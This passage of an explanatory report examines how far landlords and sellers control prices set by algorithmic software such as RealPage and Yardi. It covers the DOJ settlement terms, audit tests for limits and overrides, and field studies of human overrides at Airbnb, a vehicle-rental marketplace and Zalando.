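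### RealPage's defence

RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the company helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions in a complex housing market", according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*. He called RealPage part of the solution to the cost of housing. The company has also accused state and local politicians of attacking its software to score political points. In its statement on the settlement, RealPage says its products remain fully available and comply with the law.

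The acceptance figures give some support to the claim that landlords made their own decisions. By RealPage's measure, landlords accepted fewer than half of its recommendations for new leases, which shows that many managers were willing to choose a different rent. But this measure covers only the base rent, not the vendor rules that had already changed the recommendation or the premiums that AIRM added afterwards.

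RealPage's explanation of revenue protection is also reasonable in some cases, since fewer leases can bring in more money. It would be more convincing if landlords had been able to turn the rule off, because those who preferred a full building could then have tried for one.

RealPage has had some success with a different argument in New York, where a state law bans landlords from using such software to set rents. A federal judge temporarily blocked the law in 2026, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed in arguing that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling concerns whether a state may ban the software, so it doesn't settle how much control landlords had over their rents.

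### What Yardi's clients controlled

Yardi, a RealPage competitor, sells rent-pricing software called Revenue IQ. Renters have also sued Yardi, and the court records describe a different division of settings.

The fullest description of Yardi's Revenue IQ comes from a California case that Yardi won in October 2025. The judge's order, attached to Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment* (2025), drew on expert analysis of the source code. Users typically choose three to five comparable properties for each type of apartment, and Revenue IQ doesn't select or recommend any. The user therefore controls this setting, whereas AIRM started with competitors that RealPage chose.

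Users can also switch on a rule that predicts how many apartments will be available in 30 days, but the rule's calculation is fixed. It uses weights calculated from nationwide data, which Yardi supplies.

In a statement on an earlier lawsuit, Yardi (2023) said that Revenue IQ doesn't require landlords to charge any particular rent and regularly moves prices up and down. Yardi added that many clients use the software to keep occupancy steady, and that clients can adjust its settings to comply with rent control and emergency rent caps. The California judge didn't test all of these claims.

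Yardi still supplied some of the information behind a user's choices. Its agents phoned landlords while posing as prospective renters and recorded the rents they were quoted. Revenue IQ could use those rents when a user chose one of those landlords' buildings as a comparison. The user had no control over how Yardi collected them.

The renters argued that this made Revenue IQ part of a price-fixing scheme. The judge disagreed because the landlords who answered the phone hadn't agreed to share anything. He also found that the software couldn't use the rents one client entered to recommend prices to another. The renters then argued that competing landlords were fixing prices simply by adopting the same pricing software. He rejected that too, because the only agreement in evidence was each landlord's ordinary software licence.

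He based this conclusion partly on *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a 2025 federal appeals court decision about hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The appeals court accepted that a hotel might follow most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient, but concluded that buying them didn't restrict the hotel's freedom to set its own prices.

The ruling in Yardi's favour is weaker evidence of user control than it may seem. The case was about whether landlords had made an illegal agreement, and the first round of evidence covered only how the software used clients' data. The judge didn't measure how often landlords changed their settings or rejected recommendations.

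In December 2024, Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Washington state, refused to dismiss a similar case against Yardi. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024), he pointed to the renters' allegations that Yardi had advertised the software as a way to raise rents, and that it could work as advertised only if every client supplied confidential data. Multifamily Dive reported that Yardi denies using confidential competitor data and says it relies on each client's own records and public information.

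In October 2026, the court largely denied Yardi's request to decide the case without a trial and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. That evidence could fill a gap left by the California case, since source code can show which settings a landlord was able to change, but only the landlords' own records can show which ones they changed and why.

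## Testing whether the user controls the price

An auditor can measure a user's control by following individual prices from the software's first calculation to the customer. For each price, the auditor needs the figure before and after each limit is applied, the recommendation, the manager's decision and the price the customer saw. A business that keeps only the price the customer saw will have to record the rest for a few weeks before the audit can start.

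The auditor can use RealPage's settlement with the federal government as a benchmark because it addresses many of the built-in rules described in the previous section. The two sides proposed it in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon (2026) in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The table lists six tests beside the terms in the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

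| Test | What the auditor does | Closest term in the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Who set each limit? | Finds the person and the date | Landlords must set auto-accept limits individually |
| Can the user change it or turn it off? | Changes it and runs the calculation again | The software can't reduce the target number of leases |
| Does it treat rises and falls alike? | Feeds in equal and opposite changes | Change limits must be symmetrical, and prices can go as far below the pricing floor as above the ceiling |
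| How often does it take effect? | Counts the days when it changed the price | None |
| Does an override reach the customer? | Enters a price and asks for a quote | RealPage can't obstruct or discourage overrides |
| Do rivals know the settings? | Checks who can see them | Settings count as competitively sensitive information |

The terms bind only RealPage and are meant to make landlords compete with one another. A product could satisfy all of them and still give a landlord less control than the landlord wants.

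### Who set each limit, and whether the user can change it

The auditor lists every limit and target that can affect a price, including the vendor's own rules, and writes down who chose each number and when. If nobody at the business remembers choosing a number, it is probably a default, even if it appears on a page called "your settings".

RealPage can now offer auto-accept only if it requires the user to set the limits, including the largest rise and fall in price. A landlord with 100 buildings could still enter the old defaults of 3% a day and 8% a week for all of them in an afternoon, so the auditor should check how much the settings vary between buildings. If a downtown tower where tenants come and go has the same limits as a quiet suburban block, someone has probably copied them.

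Some settings can be changed without affecting the recommended price. To find them, the auditor changes one setting, reruns the calculation on the same data and compares the two recommendations. In the invented building, the auditor might choose a day of weak demand and raise the target from 95 apartments to 97. If the recommended rent doesn't fall, either another limit is keeping it up or the software has lowered the target again, as RealPage's revenue protection did.

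Under the settlement, RealPage can't offer a product that reduces the target number of leases, except to round it to a whole number. If the landlord needs 13 leases, the software has to price for 13, even if its model predicts that 12 tenants at a higher rent would bring in more money. A landlord who prefers 12 can still lower the target.

When users can't turn a rule off, they have to rely on the vendor's description of it or infer how it works from the recommendations. The government, however, can inspect RealPage's code and a plain-language description of what the code does, according to the Department of Justice.

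### Whether a limit treats rises and falls alike

RealPage's governor limits how far a recommendation can move from the previous day's. It must now have the same percentage limit for increases and decreases, and the user chooses the percentage.

A percentage rise followed by an equal percentage fall leaves the rent slightly lower than it started. A 5% rise takes a $2,000 rent to $2,100, and a 5% fall then takes it to $1,995. Returning to $2,000 would take a fall of only 4.76%. This slightly favours lower rents, but after ten such rises and falls the rent is still about $1,951, so an auditor can usually ignore the effect.

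A lean in the recommendations themselves matters much more. To look for one, the auditor raises the demand forecast by 10%, notes the recommended rent, then lowers the original forecast by 10% and notes the rent again. Suppose the recommended rent rises by 3% in the first case and falls by only 1% in the second. If demand alternates between strong and weak weeks, the rent rises by almost 2% every two weeks, and a $2,000 rent reaches $2,248 after 12 weeks. A symmetrical limit of 5% a week would not prevent this, because no weekly change exceeds 3%.

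Unequal responses are sometimes justified. The owner of a nearly full building has good reason to be quicker to raise rents than to cut them. The auditor should repeat the test at several occupancy levels and ask the vendor to explain any imbalance that appears at all of them.

The settlement's definition of the governor may leave a gap. It covers a percentage limit on daily changes, but the rule in the Justice Department's complaint replaced some lower rents with an average of recent ones. A product could limit increases and decreases equally and still slow decreases with an averaging rule. The Department would presumably object to this. *Justice Department Requires RealPage End Sharing Competitively Sensitive Information*, its announcement of the settlement, lists the removal or redesign of features that limited price decreases. An auditor should still test for an averaging rule separately.

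#### The pricing floor

Instead of imposing AIRM's hard floor, RealPage must now let landlords choose settings that allow recommendations to go as far below the market range as above it. The Department of Justice explains that the limit is the same percentage in both directions and that the landlord sets it.

Suppose the market range is $1,800 to $2,200 and the landlord allows recommendations up to 10% above it. The highest possible recommendation is then $2,420. The software must also be able to recommend as little as $1,620, which is 10% below $1,800. It doesn't have to recommend $1,620, but no rule tied to the market range can stop it from doing so.

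The auditor can test this by entering a forecast so weak that, without limits, the software would choose a rent below $1,620. The recommendation should fall to $1,620 and stop there. With a change limit of 3% a day, the fall from $2,000 to $1,620 takes seven days, so a one-day test would suggest that the floor was still in place even if it had been removed.

RealPage also has to calculate the range without competitors' private data, which could raise the floor in some markets. If a rival advertises an apartment at $1,900 a month but offers an unadvertised free month on a one-year lease, the tenant pays an average of about $1,742 a month. The old range used rents after discounts, but one built from public data would count this apartment at $1,900. The landlord's freedom to go below the floor is therefore more important than it looks.

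The government has since sought a stricter rule for landlords. Under a settlement that the Department of Justice proposed in July 2026, Willow Bridge can't use another company's pricing software if the software's rent floors or limits on decreases depend on competitors' rents. The department says Pinnacle, another landlord in the lawsuit, agreed to the same restriction in September.

#### Sold-out mode

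RealPage can keep the rule that raises the recommended rent when a floor plan reaches its target, but the calculation can use only the building's own information. In the earlier example, a rule that used the building's own highest recent rent would stop at $2,200 instead of $2,400.

Sold-out mode still raises the recommended rent when a building reaches its target, but the settlement doesn't require a matching cut when the building is far below it. The ordinary calculation may cut the rent anyway, but an auditor should check how quickly.

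### How often each limit takes effect

The auditor counts the days each limit changed the price and records the size of each change. The table shows what 90 days of records might look like for the invented building.

| Limit | Set by | Days it changed the rent | Average change on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor based on the market range | Vendor | 36 | +$40 |
| 3% daily limit, on falls | Landlord | 6 | +$15 |
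| 3% daily limit, on rises | Landlord | 2 | −$12 |
| Ceiling of $2,400 | Landlord | 0 | None |

Averaged over all 90 days, the vendor's floor raised the rent by $16 a day, while the landlord's limits together raised it by less than a dollar. Counting settings alone might wrongly suggest that the landlord was in charge, because the landlord had chosen most of them.

These figures are approximate because each day's rent depends on the previous day's. If the software can recalculate past dates, a better test is to rerun all 90 days without the vendor's floor and compare the two series of rents.

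The settlement does not limit how often a rule can determine the rent. A rule could treat increases and decreases alike, respond to the user's settings and still determine the rent on most days.

### Whether an override reaches the customer

The simplest test is to enter an unusual price, such as $1,903, and then ask for a quote as a customer would. The auditor should request quotes for several lease lengths and move-in dates, and check the next day whether the override is still there.

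A single quote can be misleading, so the auditor should repeat the test with a different override. In the previous section's example, a manager entered $1,900 and the software added a 3% premium, so a twelve-month lease cost $1,957. If the manager enters $1,850 instead, the lease costs $1,905.50. The $50 cut lowers the rent by $51.50, so the manager can influence the rent. But the manager can't choose it, because the customer still pays 3% more than the manager entered.

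If the second quote is the same as the first, some later rule is setting the price and the override has no effect.

RealPage can't prohibit or discourage overrides, or impede them "in any way". It also can't reward landlords for accepting recommendations, or its own staff for getting landlords to accept them. These terms concern the recommendation and don't prevent the software from adding a premium after the manager has decided, though RealPage now generally has to calculate rents for individual apartments without using competitors' private data.

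The auditor can check whether an obstacle remains by timing 20 acceptances and 20 overrides. If one click accepts all 20 recommendations and 20 overrides take ten minutes, a busy manager has a strong reason to accept. The settlement allows a landlord to record why its managers reject recommendations, so a box for entering the reason isn't necessarily an obstacle. It matters whether the landlord asked for the box or the vendor made it compulsory.

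The auditor should also ask managers what happened the last time they disagreed with a pricing advisor. A complaint to the manager's boss can discourage overrides more than a slow screen does, and it won't appear in the software's records.

### Whether rivals know the settings

A landlord can choose every limit itself and still lose some independence if competitors know what it chose. Greystar may have lost some independence when its director told Willow Bridge which auto-accept limits Greystar used.

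Suppose those limits were RealPage's defaults, which let rent fall by at most 8% a week. If a Greystar apartment rents for $2,000, a competitor knows that the rent won't drop below $1,840 within a week unless a person intervenes. The competitor can then keep its rent high with less fear that Greystar will undercut it. If the competitor also discloses its limits, Greystar has the same reassurance.

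The settlement treats a landlord's settings as competitively sensitive information, like its signed rents and pricing strategy. RealPage's advisors can't pass one landlord's private information to another to help set rents, and RealPage can't hold meetings where landlords discuss pricing strategies. An advisor may still discuss settings with one landlord at a time, using only public information and that landlord's own data. Meetings about how the software works are also allowed, so a monitor would have to decide when a conversation about a feature turns into a discussion of pricing strategy.

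Greystar and Willow Bridge exchanged their information directly, and RealPage's settlement doesn't stop landlords from talking to each other. Willow Bridge's settlement would probably stop Willow Bridge from doing so. It bars the company from giving competitors sensitive information, asking them for it or using it to set rents, whether it comes by email, by text message or in a meeting, according to the Department of Justice.

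Competitors can also guess a user's limits without being told, if the vendor's defaults are common knowledge and most users keep them. The auditor should therefore ask who can see the settings, including any advisors who also work for competitors, and check whether the user's limits are the vendor's defaults.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Vendors and their critics both use acceptance rates as evidence about whether the user controls the price. The Department's complaint gives three figures for how closely landlords' final rents matched RealPage's recommendations.

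| Gap between recommendation and final floor plan rent | Share of final rents | Range for a $2,000 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1% (RealPage's definition of acceptance) | 40–50% | $1,980 to $2,020 |
| Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% | $1,950 to $2,050 |
| Within 5% | More than 85% | $1,900 to $2,100 |

An acceptance rate means little without its cutoff, which is how far a landlord's price can be from the recommendation and still count as following it. For the same behaviour, landlords appear to reject most recommendations when the cutoff is 1% and to follow nearly all of them when it is 5%.

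The spread is the percentage gap between the recommendation and the price the customer pays. It doesn't require a cutoff, so an auditor who has it for every price can see the 2% disagreements as well as the 10% ones. But the auditor should separate the manager's part of the spread from the software's. In the override example, the manager tried to go 0.9% below the $1,917 recommendation, but the customer paid 2.1% above it.

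A small gap between the recommended rent and the actual rent doesn't prove that the recommendation influenced the price. Rents usually change slowly, and a manager who knows the local market may arrive at nearly the same figure as the software. Even a manager who never opens the software can appear to accept its advice. If the rent stays at $1,985 and the software recommends $2,000, the gap is less than 1%.

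To measure influence, the auditor has to know what the manager would have charged without the recommendation. The table shows three invented cases.

| Manager's price without advice | Recommendation | Final price | Spread | Accepted, by the 1% rule? | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,985 | $2,000 | $1,985 | 0.75% | Yes | None |
| $1,995 | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0% | Yes | +$5 |
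| $1,900 | $2,000 | $1,960 | 2% | No | +$60 |

The recommendation had by far its largest effect in the case that counts as a rejection.

A business can fill in the first column by asking managers to write down a price before they see the recommendation. This is easy, but a manager who has just committed to a figure may stick to it more than usual. A better method is a randomised test, in which the business hides the recommendations for some randomly chosen floor plans for several weeks and managers price those by themselves. If rents average $30 more where managers can see the recommendations, the recommendations raised rents by about $30. Hiding them for single days wouldn't work as well, because managers would remember the previous day's figure.

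A business that can't run an experiment can at least compare the spread with a simple benchmark. If 85% of final rents are within 5% of the recommendation, but 90% are within 5% of the previous day's rent, the 85% is weak evidence that managers follow the software. The complaint includes no such comparison for its three figures.

### Criticism of the settlement

The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement of competition law, argued that the settlement might not stop RealPage from raising rents. In the institute's comment to the government, David Fisher made the same point about acceptance rates, that a recommendation can influence even landlords who reject it. He argued that the spread is therefore a better measure, and that the settlement does not take it into account.

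Fisher gives the example of software that recommends an arbitrary 20% rent increase to every landlord using it in a market. Each landlord guesses that its competitors have seen something similar, so all of them feel safe raising rents by 10%. Rents rise across the market, although nobody accepted the recommendation and the software used no private data.

The example also shows how the spread can mislead. The landlord would otherwise have charged $2,000, the software recommends $2,400, and the landlord charges $2,200, a spread of 8.3%. An auditor who treated a wide spread as a sign of independence would conclude that the landlord had ignored the software. The auditor would find the 10% increase only by comparing the rent with what the landlord would otherwise have charged.

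The settlement offers some protection against this. If landlords chose a governor limit of 3% a day, the software would need seven days to recommend a 20% increase, giving managers time to notice that apartments weren't filling. But a limit on each change doesn't prevent the same slow increase at every building. Fisher objects more broadly that competitors can coordinate through shared pricing rules even without shared data, and that the government hasn't explained how the settlement prevents this. The example is hypothetical, but Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment gives it some support, because part of the price increase there came from both sellers seeing the same suggestion.

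The comment also raises two objections about data. First, the ban on using competitors' private data in the nightly calculation exempts data that a landlord finds and types in itself. This could matter a lot in a market with only a few large landlords. Second, Fisher says RealPage may train its models on such data, but the proposed judgment appears to forbid that.

The other objection is that the settlement's definition of a competing property is ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep using private data from all its clients to recommend rents to each of them. The Department of Justice had already written that recommendations would rely only on the owner's own private data and on public data, with narrow exceptions, which supports the stricter reading. Fisher accepts that other parts of the settlement also support that reading, but wanted the wording fixed because RealPage has an incentive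 to choose the looser one.

After considering the eight comments it received, the Department of Justice reaffirmed its support for the judgment in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026), published on 8 May. Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the department told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem of landlords using the software to inflate rents.

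### What happens now that the judgment is in force

The court has entered the RealPage judgment, according to the proposed judgment against Willow Bridge that the Department of Justice (2026) filed in July. RealPage had 180 days to change its products after the court entered an order filed with the settlement in November 2025, so the changes should have been in place by about the middle of 2026.

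A monitor selected by the government and paid by RealPage will check the product features and the use of data. The monitor can interview staff and collect documents, and reports to the government once a year. The monitor serves for three years, which the government can extend by up to 18 months. No report appears to have become public by early December 2026, so there is still no independent evidence of whether RealPage's products now pass the tests above.

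RealPage's compliance officer must also audit the software features, and its general counsel must certify each year that the company has followed the rules. If the government decides within five years that the judgment hasn't fully fixed the problem, it can ask the court for further measures. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

RealPage says the settlement will "bless" the legality of current and future changes to its products, according to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025). Several of the states still suing RealPage have told the court that the federal deal doesn't resolve their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Even if a product is legal, that doesn't show that a landlord's overrides reach the customer.

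### Feeling in control and having control

Experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) suggest that if an auditor asked managers whether they feel in control instead of running these tests, the answers would be unreliable.

In one study, researchers asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of an algorithm they knew was imperfect. In one of the experiments, some participants could use the algorithm's forecasts only without changes, while others could adjust each one by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentile points. Just under half of those who couldn't make changes chose the algorithm, compared with about 70% of those who could.

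People who could move a forecast by only 2 points were about as willing to use the algorithm as those who could move it by 10. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people wanted some control over the result but cared little about how much they had. In another experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process and thought better of the algorithm.

Being able to adjust the algorithm's forecasts helped participants and didn't deceive them. Those who could make adjustments used the algorithm more, and they earned more because it was usually more accurate than they were. The algorithm gave participants the accurate forecasts they wanted, but a pricing vendor may want something different from its customer and can use the same preference for control less benignly. For example, it may overstate price changes to get a manager's attention.

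Suppose a vendor lets the manager of the invented building adjust each recommendation by up to 2%. With a recommendation of $1,917, the manager can choose any rent from $1,879 to $1,955, but not the $2,000 the manager thinks is right. If the experiments are a guide, the manager may be quite happy with this arrangement. Acceptance rates would also make the manager appear to have more control, because RealPage's 1% rule would count every full 2% adjustment as a rejection.

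Managers' opinions are still worth collecting if the auditor compares them with the records. The auditor could ask each manager to estimate what share of last month's overrides reached customers unchanged, and then calculate the actual share. A manager who says "nearly all" when the actual share is one in three has been relying on a control that mostly doesn't work.

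## Choosing between limits and approvals, or combining them

A business that has checked that its limits and overrides both work still has to decide which to rely on.

| | Limits set in advance | Approval of each recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors | Stop at the floor or ceiling, at any hour | Usually obvious to a reviewer who reads the price |
| Small persistent bias | Passes | Passes, because each price looks normal |
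| Local knowledge | Only what the user knew when setting the limits | Anything the reviewer knows that day |
| Speed | Prices change within minutes | Prices wait for the reviewer |
| Labour | Some hours to set up, then an occasional check | Grows with the number of prices |
| Accountability | Someone chose the range | Someone accepted the price, perhaps without time to check it |
| Dependence on the vendor | The vendor's software picks every price inside the range | The vendor's number is the starting point for every decision |

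Approval is clearly better than limits only in using local knowledge, and a limit can reflect some of that knowledge. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, give the example of a petrol station whose software recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows the station around the corner charges $4.80, so he or she caps the price at $5.00.

Chen and colleagues worked out mathematically when such a cap helps. A fixed cap usually adds nothing in the long run if the software gets closer to the best price as it collects more data. It can still help, however much data there is, if the software ignores competitors, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted records. Their detailed results for these three cases use linear regression, which is simpler than most commercial pricing software.

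### When a single price is worth reviewing

A business should review a price individually when:

chance of error × cost of the error × chance that the reviewer corrects it > cost of review

An online seller might reprice a phone case every day, while a landlord might let an apartment for twelve months at about $2,000 a month. A wrong price for the phone case would lose the seller $6 before the next day's recalculation. If the rent were 5% too low, the landlord would lose $100 a month, or $1,200 over the lease, and couldn't correct it until the lease ended. The person who reviews prices for approval earns $25 an hour.

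| | Phone case | Twelve-month lease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of an error | $6 | $1,200 |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects it | 50% | 50% |
| Expected benefit of review | $0.15 | $30 |
| Cost of review | $0.42 (one minute) | $2.08 (five minutes) |

Reviewing the lease is clearly worthwhile, but reviewing the phone case loses 27 cents each time. A ten-second review of the phone case would still lose money if the hurried reviewer corrected one error in ten, because it would cost 7 cents and the benefit would fall to 3 cents.

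The seller and the landlord need only a rough estimate of the error rate. They could get one by having someone thoroughly check 200 randomly chosen recommendations. If 10 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%. Review is worthwhile for the phone case only above 14% and for the lease above about 0.35%, so this estimate would favor reviewing the lease but not the phone case.

The timing of reviews matters more, because the landlord gets a new recommendation every day but may sign a lease only once a fortnight. Fourteen daily reviews cost about $29 per lease, almost all of the $30 benefit. It is cheaper to review the rent once, when a prospective tenant asks for a quote.

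The rule also assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct price to a wrong one. Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of the correct rents, and each mistake costs $1,200. That reduces the $30 benefit by $22.80, leaving barely enough to cover the cost of the review. At 3%, the reduction is $34.20, so the landlord would lose money even if the review were free.

### Review by exception

Under review by exception, prices within the limits take effect automatically and a person reviews the rest. Suppose a business receives 480 price recommendations a day and 95% of them fall within its limits. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of the other 24 finishes in two hours. Reviewing all 480 would take eight hours, even at one minute each.

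The business can also set limits based on how much time it has for review. A reviewer with one hour a day can check 12 prices, so the limits should let 97.5% of recommendations through without review. The business can test several possible limits on the past three months of recommendations to see which comes closest to that share.

The number of exceptions will vary from day to day. When a storm closes the airport, the same limits might hold back 240 hotel prices, which would take 20 hours to review. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds less to an algorithm's warnings after seeing too many of them. If price reviewers behave the same way, they will correct a smaller share of errors on the days with the most errors. A business should decide beforehand what happens to prices that nobody has time to review.

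Besides large changes, prices for uncommon products or unfamiliar clients may be worth sending to a person. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a dissertation, finds that human judgement is better in these two cases, although a model of how salespeople set prices usually makes better decisions than they do because it is consistent and can handle far more quotes. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) tested this kind of model at an aluminium retailer, where each salesperson saw recommendations based on their own past pricing. A hotel could apply the dissertation's finding by sending the prices for a newly renovated suite to a person until the software has a season of bookings to learn from.

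Software can't flag a price as wrong when the reason is missing from its data, such as a road closure that will keep guests away that night. So the reviewer needs to be able to open and override any price, including the 456 that have already taken effect.

### Errors that no single price reveals

Suppose all 480 recommendations are rents, and each is 2% too low. An apartment that should cost $2,000 costs $1,960. The $40 difference is within a 3% daily change limit, and a reviewer who opened that recommendation would have no reason to object. If the landlord would have rented out all 480 apartments at the right rent, the error costs $19,200 a month, or $230,400 a year. If the rents are 2% too high instead, the tenants pay the difference, and nobody at the landlord's office has much reason to look for the error.

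Approving every rent by hand wouldn't catch this, because people don't know the right rent to within 2%. Suppose an experienced manager's own estimates typically miss by 10% in either direction. For one apartment, a 2% gap between the manager's figure and the software's means nothing. But the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates:

error of the average = 10% ÷ √(number of estimates)

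With 400 estimates, the error in the average is 0.5%, so a 2% bias in the software's prices stands out. A manager who prices four apartments a day before seeing the recommendation will have 400 estimates after 100 working days. The apartments have to be a random sample, because the apartments that the limits hold back are unusual. The method also depends on the manager's errors cancelling out. If the manager always prices a little low, the software's prices will look too high even when they are correct.

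The business should also track overall figures every week, such as the average price, the number of price rises and falls, and the share of stock sold. It can limit these too. For example, a landlord could require approval before the average rent moves more than 3% in a month, which would catch gradual changes that a daily limit allows.

A small bias doesn't always cost the business much. In the invented 100-room hotel, revenue is highest at $112.50, where it is $10,125 a night. A price 2% higher or lower loses only about $4 of that, because the change in the number of guests almost makes up for the change in price. The loss is much larger when the sale would have happened anyway, as with the apartments.

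### Dividing the price between platform and host

A persistent bias can also come from the vendor's incentives. Airbnb takes a percentage of what guests pay, so it earns most when a host's revenue is highest, but the host also has to clean the room and answer messages. If each occupied room in the invented hotel costs $30 to service, profit is highest at $127.50, which is $15 above the price that maximises revenue. A user who approves prices one at a time might never notice that they are consistently too low.

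Huang (2021), in *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, estimated that the median Airbnb host in San Francisco had a cost of about $38 a night, including the value of their time, compared with a median price of $150. Huang also estimated that only about 15% of listings had prices that responded fully to demand. Another 35% belonged to hosts who could vary prices as the date approached but found it too much trouble to do so often. The hosts of the remaining half didn't vary prices as the date approached.

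In 2019 Airbnb changed its pricing screen to let hosts set an automatic last-minute discount, which helped Huang tell those groups apart. Some hosts immediately set a steep discount, which suggests that only the effort had been stopping them. Most still didn't use the option, so Huang concluded that they found the pricing problem itself too difficult.

Huang then simulated the market under different designs, using data from May 2015 to December 2017. The table shows prices in the last month before arrival.

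| Who sets the price | Median price | Median occupancy | Median host's profit per quarter | Hosts worse off than now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts, as observed | $134 | 73% | $2,350 | – |
| Hosts who price perfectly with no effort | $120 | 77% | $2,440 | 1% |
| Airbnb, to maximise revenue | $99 | 90% | $2,160 | 56% |
| Hosts, with an ideal pricing screen | $130 | 74% | $2,380 | 0% |
| Airbnb sets the variation, hosts set the level | $118 | 79% | $2,420 | 9% |

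In the last design, Airbnb announces a percentage adjustment for each night, which also depends on how far ahead the guest books. The host sees the adjustments and chooses one base price for the quarter:

price = base price × (1 + Airbnb's adjustment)

If Airbnb adds 25% for a Saturday in June, a host with a base price of $120 charges $150. A host with higher costs might choose $140 and charge $175. Airbnb uses its knowledge of demand to set the adjustment, and the host uses the base price to account for costs that Airbnb leaves out. This gives the median host more than three-quarters of the possible gain in profit. It works only if Airbnb commits to leaving the overall price level to the host, because otherwise it could cancel a high base price by lowering every adjustment.

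In the simulation, the ideal screen makes changing prices effortless but achieves only a third of the gain, which is discouraging for approval. A faster screen helps a reviewer who already knows the right price. Some of the nine hotels' managers may have known it, but many of these hosts didn't.

The results come from a model, and Airbnb has never offered this design. Its pricing has also changed since 2017. According to RentalScaleUp's *Airbnb Is Building Its Own AI Pricing Model*, the company is now developing a new pricing model, which still won't include a host's costs or bookings on other sites. The argument for letting hosts set the level therefore still applies.

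#### A field test with vehicle owners

*The Limits of Centralized Pricing in Online Marketplaces* (Filippas, Jagabathula and Sundararajan, 2021) describes a similar experiment with real owners on a vehicle-rental marketplace. The company randomly assigned 1,218 owners to three groups for about two months. Most kept setting their own prices. The company set every price for the second group. For the third, it set the price but owners could raise or lower it by up to 30%. The table compares the second and third groups with the owners who kept full control.

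| | Platform sets the price | Platform sets it, owner can shift it by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who left | +30.5 points | +15 points |
| Share of time vehicles were available | −18.9 points | −12.2 points |
| Bookings cancelled by owners | +19.8 points | +12.6 points |
| Revenue | +53.2% | +51.4% |
| Hours rented | +135% | +100% |
| Revenue per hour rented | −26.2% | −12.9% |

Letting owners shift the platform's price halved the increase in departures and cost almost no revenue. By the end, only 41.8% of the owners with this option were using it to charge more, so the platform's price apparently suited many of the others. But owners with the option were still much more likely to leave than owners with full control, 8.9% of whom left.

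Filippas and colleagues think costs explain the owners' reaction better than a possible preference for having some control, like the one people showed in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments. Owners whose prices the platform set entirely earned 36.1% less per mile driven, compared with 23.3% less for those who could shift the price. New and long-standing owners also reacted similarly, so the reaction was probably not just a dislike of change.

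The revenue figures cover only owners who stayed, and they include bookings that cheaper vehicles took from other owners in the same market. After the experiment, the platform gave everyone in that market the version with the 30% range. Filippas and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that revenue then rose 11.8%, far less than in the experiment. Over the next year and a half, owners on average set their prices 3 to 6% above the platform's.

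Both studies favour a user-set parameter that moves every price. It takes little work and corrects a bias that price floors and case-by-case approval would probably miss. It can't help with a road closure that affects one night, because it would also change the prices for all the other nights.

### Automatic prices with overrides at Zalando

Each week, an algorithm at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, picks a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. The company limits the size of the discount and how far a price can move in a week. Managers who specialise in a type of clothing can override the algorithm wherever they choose, but only to cut the price further.

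Another manager at Zalando then approves the overrides for each country in batches that can contain thousands of products, according to *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). This manager checks whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, a check that review by exception lacks, and doesn't look at individual prices. Overrides affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

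Huelden and colleagues ran two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' overrides of the algorithm's prices for randomly chosen groups of similar products and applied them as usual for the rest. Before each override took effect, they used Zalando's forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They ranked the overrides by this difference.

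The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk, it included only the lower-ranked half of overrides. The managers who proposed the discounts didn't know about the experiment. The second lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries, regardless of how their overrides ranked. The table shows what happened to the products with blocked overrides.

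| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Price | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lowest-ranked half | +30% | −60% | +237% |
| Second experiment: all | +14% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: lower-ranked half | +14% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second experiment: higher-ranked half | +14% | −51% | −32% |

The 237% is so large partly because these products would otherwise have earned little or lost money. It still shows that many overrides were bad. One likely reason is that managers chose the same discount for every country, whereas the algorithm could vary it. But blocking the higher-ranked overrides cut profit by about a third.

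The ranking was therefore useful, even though it came from the same kind of forecast that the managers were overruling. Huelden and colleagues recommend using it to block bad overrides and let good ones through. A business could be less strict and ask managers to confirm overrides that are forecast to do poorly. The business should decide for itself where to put such a check, because a vendor could use it to discourage overrides in general, as RealPage allegedly did by requiring written reasons.

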